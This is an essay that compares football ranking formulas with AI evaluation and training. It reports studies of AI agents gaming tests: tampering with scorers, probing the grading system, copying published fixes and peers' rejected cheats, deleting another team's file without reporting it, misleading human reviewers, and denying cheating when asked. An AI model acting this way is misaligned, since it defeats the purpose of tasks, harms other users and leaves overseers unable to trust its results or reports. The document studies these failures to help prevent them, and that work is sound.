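The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

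| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0–19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four models that anyone can download | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The order of neighbouring models in the table means little, because 25 scenarios are too few to measure a rate precisely. According to Faisal, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, and Google's models alone span most of it. So the way companies now train AI doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

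The average also doesn't show how the cheating is distributed. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, and so would a model that cheated in one of every 25 runs of every scenario. The first has a single fault that its developer might find and fix, while the second has a general tendency to cheat. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to some of the AI developers it ranks.

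Cheating can greatly inflate other scores. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 records. When the instructions didn't warn against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent legitimately. In the earlier formula, score = q + g + e, gaming (g) contributed about 15 of the 41.5 points.

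Earlier audits had found much less cheating. By Kouremetis's account, the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3 percent of its logs from a cybersecurity benchmark called Cybench. The models and conditions differed, but so did the chance of detection. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating that its software flagged, and it warns that the software may have missed others. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and tested the monitor against cases of cheating that people had identified. It treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may also have missed cases. As with errors in the BCS computer rankings, a low count may mean either that there were few cases or that people couldn't detect them.

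### Closing one exploit

After the BCS barred its computer rankings from counting margin of victory, coaches could still use big wins to impress poll voters. Kouremetis found that AI agents also switch from one exploit to another. The strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but much of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the system that ran the test. Four models cheated more with the warnings than without them.

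The agents replaced only some of the cheating that the instructions prevented, so cheating fell by about three quarters overall. That is a better result than anyone has documented for the BCS ban. But these models had finished training, so their behavior was no longer changing. During training, a surviving exploit that still earned the reward would become more common with every round.

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model, describes how developers made a training reward harder to game. The model practised fixing known bugs in real software projects, and its reward depended on whether the repaired program passed its tests. Some agents found and copied the fix that the project's programmers had already published, which the tests couldn't distinguish from a fix the agent had worked out. The developers removed leaked solutions, restricted network access, and used a "hack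 agent" to look for remaining weaknesses. They repeated the process until the hack agent found none.

The BCS organizers could have run a similar test by altering past results before they adopted a formula. The test is limited because the hack agent searches far less than training does. Suppose an agent would find a certain exploit once in 100,000 attempts. A thousand probes would have about a 1 percent chance of finding it, but a million training attempts would find it about ten times, and training would reward it each time. Developers therefore have to keep looking for new exploits while training runs.

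Cheating may spread even when it is caught. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| First round, with an empty record | 33% |
| After seeing a cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
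| After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat | 34% |
| New problem, after earlier seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem, after earlier seeing an empty record | 32% |

Most agents copied a cheat even when the record merely labelled it "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. The first-round figure is harder to interpret because the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which an agent could take as permission to cheat. But those instructions don't explain why agents who saw a cheat cheated more than agents who didn't. Developers who let agents read one another's rejected work may be teaching them how to cheat.

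### Averaging several graders

AI developers can average the scores of several reward models (the systems that predict people's preferences), much as the BCS averaged its computer rankings. Averaging reduces each grader's individual mistakes but leaves the mistakes they share. If the shared error has a variance of B, each grader's own error has a variance of V, and there are n graders, then

variance of the average's error = B + V/n

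With B at 0.25 and V at 1, the typical error is 1.12 for one grader and 0.67 for five, and adding more graders can't bring it below 0.5. The remaining error was fairly stable in football, but in training the system keeps moving towards answers that the graders overrate, and it gains the most from answers that all of them overrate.

Two experiments from 2023 fit this description. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that combining graders cautiously, such as by using the lowest score, greatly reduced gaming and in some tests almost eliminated it. But their graders learned from a larger reward model whose scores were also treated as correct, so they had little chance to pick up a shared bias from it. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues also found that groups of graders beat single ones. Groups did better when their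 members were trained separately from the start than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But no combination eliminated reward hacking, because all the graders made similar errors.

Adding graders helps, but five graders of similar origin help less than five independent ones. The BCS computer rankings had the same limitation after 2002, because none of them could use game scores. Taking the lowest grade protects against a grader that is too generous, whereas dropping the highest and lowest, as the BCS did, may discard the only grade that reflects detected cheating.

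### Submitting the best of many versions

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous AI systems and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula Peter Wolfe published for his football ranking. Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few companies distorted the leaderboard by testing many private versions of a system and publishing only the best. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

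Choosing the best result raises a rating even when every version is equally good, because the highest of many scores has usually had good luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted the same system twice under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other systems between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a typical error of about 11. If errors follow a bell curve, publishing only the best rating produces these average gains:

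| Identical versions tested | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 22 |

LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so their ratings don't differ by more than chance. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can hide its lower scores exploits chance differences.

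The size of the effect is harder to establish. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing 20. By the arithmetic in the table, versions would typically have to differ by about 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, says the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a typical error of 5 points. Both sides had an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. The test with identical copies supports an effect of moderate size, at least when each version has few votes.

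LMArena also argues that private testing leads to real improvement because it helps companies find their best version. This is partly right. Suppose the true quality of 27 versions typically varies by 10 points and luck by 11. The best-rated version will then score about 30 points above the average one. A little under half of that lead will be real, but the leaderboard score will include all of it.

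New votes on the published version reduce the part of its score due to luck, because they don't depend on the earlier selection. In 2025, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, the score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. If new and old votes count equally, adding 2,000 to the 3,000 already cast removes only 40 percent of the luck. Counting only the new votes would remove all of it. Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, still allows private testing of several versions under its April 2026 policy. It marks their scores as preliminary until "enough fresh votes" arrive, without giving a number, and reports the private results only to the developer.

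Private testing also lets companies collect users' requests and train on them, an advantage that votes on a new version can't correct for. Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in one training mix from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the leaderboard itself. It does show that a model can improve greatly on one kind of test without improving as much elsewhere.

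A company that tests 27 versions of a model and submits the best one is more like the BCS organizers than a football team, which can play each season only once. The organizers could choose among many possible formulas and announce one that would have got the previous season right. The remedy is similar for companies and organizers. A company should have to publish every version's result, as Singh and colleagues recommend, or choose a version first and have it rated only on new votes.

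### Reviewers who can be misled

Having people check automated grades sometimes works. NIST's reviewers could confirm whether an agent had cheated because they had a record of its actions. But reviewing only the flagged cases corrects false alarms without catching the cases the grader missed.

Suppose agents cheat in 1,000 of 100,000 runs, and a monitor catches 80 percent of the cheats but also flags 1 percent of the honest runs. Reviewers will see 1,790 flagged runs, of which 800 are cheats, and can clear the other 990. The remaining 200 cheats will go unflagged. To estimate that number, reviewers would also have to check a random sample of unflagged runs. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about two cheats, so a reliable estimate takes a lot of work. Without one, the monitor would be judged only on the cheats it caught.

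People are less reliable when they have to judge an answer instead of a record of actions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. Training on human preferences made the model's answers more convincing but no more accurate. After this training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for programming problems, although nobody had instructed the model to mislead them. The participants might have done better with more time or better tools, but a company that needs millions of judgements can't spend long on each one.

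Asking an AI system whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that all five models in a set of UK government cybersecurity tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

A reviewer, like someone who overrules a football ranking, therefore needs information that the formula lacks and that the evaluated party can't easily manipulate. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) creates such information in advance by planting exploits in computing tasks. An agent that uses one leaves evidence that software can recognise, so the test doesn't depend on a person or an AI judge noticing the cheat. Planted exploits show how readily an agent cheats when it has the chance, but an agent may also find one that nobody planted.

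Using reviewers' decisions as rewards is also more dangerous than using them as audits. If a developer trains a system on every reviewer's approval, the system will learn what gets past reviewers. Developers can preserve an independent check by keeping some reviewers' judgements out of training, just as test designers keep some questions private.

### Where the comparison fails

A football team plays about a dozen games a season, and luck affects many of the results. A coach therefore learns little from them about whether a particular way of gaming the standings works, and has to reason it out or copy someone else. An AI system in training can instead use trial and error over an enormous number of attempts, and can find exploits that no designer imagined without anyone intending it. The speed of training also helps the designer, who can train the same system under two different rewards and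 compare the results. The BCS organizers could never replay a season with real teams under a different formula.

Coaches care about things outside the score. Several basketball coaches said they avoided running up margins that would have improved their ranking, mostly to protect their players. A coach who humiliates an opponent may also have to face the same team next year. A reward function has no such restraint unless someone adds it. The low rates at the top of Gray Swan's table suggest that developers can train a similar restraint into their systems, or at least into how the systems behave in tests. But Vaid's agents followed their teammates' example even when that meant cheating, so a group of agents won't necessarily develop a norm against cheating on its own.

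Rankings are also zero-sum, because one team can rise only if another falls. Padding that every team does equally cancels out, and a team that loses a place has a reason to investigate and complain, as Miami did in 2000 and Texas did in 2008. In most AI training, rewarding one attempt doesn't lower the reward for another, so if a system pads all its answers equally, every score rises and nobody loses a place. Some training methods do compare attempts at the same task, but an attempt that cheats still has an advantage over those that don't, until all of them cheat. The football comparison fits leaderboards better than it fits training, because leaderboards rank competing companies that know the rules and can lose business.

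Finally, a football team can't change the scoreboard, but AI agents may be able to access the files or programs that grade them, as the models in *Countdown-Code* could. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined an incident at OpenAI, concluded that the agents involved seemed mainly motivated by learning how their scorer worked. The closest BCS parallel is the coaches' poll, in which coaches helped score their own teams. Excluding every coach with a financial interest would have left almost no voters, but a developer can run the grader on a separate system without losing any information.

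### The lessons compared

| Lesson from football | For AI training | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the credit for a measure that is easy to inflate | Supported | Correcting for answer length and bounding rewards both reduced gaming in tests |
| Averaging removes individual errors but not shared ones | Supported | Groups of reward models beat single ones, but still reward errors that all of them make |
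| A rule or result chosen because it looks best will look better than it is | Supported | Identical systems get different ratings, so publishing only the best one exploits luck; the size of the effect is in dispute |
| Closing one route to a higher score moves gaming to another | Supported with changes | Warnings moved some cheating elsewhere but reduced the total; the direct evidence comes from tests of finished models |
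| Keep the evaluated party from supplying its own score | Supported with changes | The rule has to cover the grader's files and programs as well as its votes |
| Publish the method so that outsiders can check it | Supported with changes | Outsiders need access, but systems in training shouldn't see the test answers or other agents' cheats |
| Let people overrule the formula when they know something it doesn't | Supported with changes | Reviewers need evidence that the system can't shape, and some of their judgements should stay out of training |
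| Reputation and sportsmanship restrain gaming | Unsupported | A reward contains no such restraint unless developers add it, and agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them |
| Rivals who lose out will expose gaming | Unsupported | Most training has no losing rival, though leaderboards do |
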